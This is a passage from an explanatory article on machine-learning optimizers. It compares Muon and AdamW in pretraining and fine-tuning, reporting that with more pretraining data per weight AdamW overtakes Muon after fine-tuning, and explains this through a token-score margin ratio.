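Using Muon for both stages avoids the mismatch but doesn't guarantee a better final model. In Liu, Wang and Zhang's experiments, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after pretraining (2.974 compared with 3.010). Its loss was also 0.25 to 0.31 lower on the three downstream datasets before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its advantage depended on the task and could disappear on mathematics. Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest, based on an experiment with artificial text, that Muon memorises more readily, which would hurt most when the fine-tuning dataset is small.

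*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The pretraining runs used models of 30 to 600 million weights and up to 154 billion tokens. Like Liu, Wang and Zhang, Li and colleagues judged each model by its best combinations of learning and forgetting.

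Muon had lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data. It was also better after fine-tuning when the models had been pretrained on little data, but AdamW overtook it with more. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. The point varied between fine-tuning datasets, but larger models generally reached it at fewer tokens per weight.

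Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning can't explain the reversal, because Li, Gai and colleagues fine-tuned the Muon models with both Muon and AdamW and used the best results from either. The reversal also remained when they chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning, rather than those that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the *Nexus* finding that Muon and AdamW have the same downstream loss at equal pretraining loss. *Nexus* tested the models before fine-tuning, and models that are equally good at that stage can differ in how much they forget later. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned their language models and found Muon better, but they reported only perplexity on the new task, and a model can learn a new task well while forgetting more of its earlier training.

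To explain the extra forgetting, Li, Gai and colleagues looked at the scores a model gives every possible next token. They subtracted the wrong tokens' average score from the right token's score, then divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the right token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. Doubling all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, so larger weights can't raise it just by scaling up the output. When the ratio is higher, random changes to the scores are less likely to put a wrong token first.

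Muon's models had the higher ratio when pretraining data was limited, and AdamW's had it when data was plentiful, consistent with the fine-tuning results. The team also proved that the balance shifts in this direction in a simple linear memory after one training step. The proof is only a partial explanation because it compares Muon with gradient descent, not AdamW.

The trend with model size is the part of this result that matters most for current practice, but it is also the least certain. Kim and colleagues note that developers now train some models on as many as 2,000 tokens per weight, far beyond the points where AdamW overtook Muon. If the trend continues, a large model pretrained with Muon could have lower pretraining loss than one pretrained with AdamW and still be worse after fine-tuning. But the largest model in the comparison had 600 million weights, less than a thousandth of the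 size of Kimi K2.
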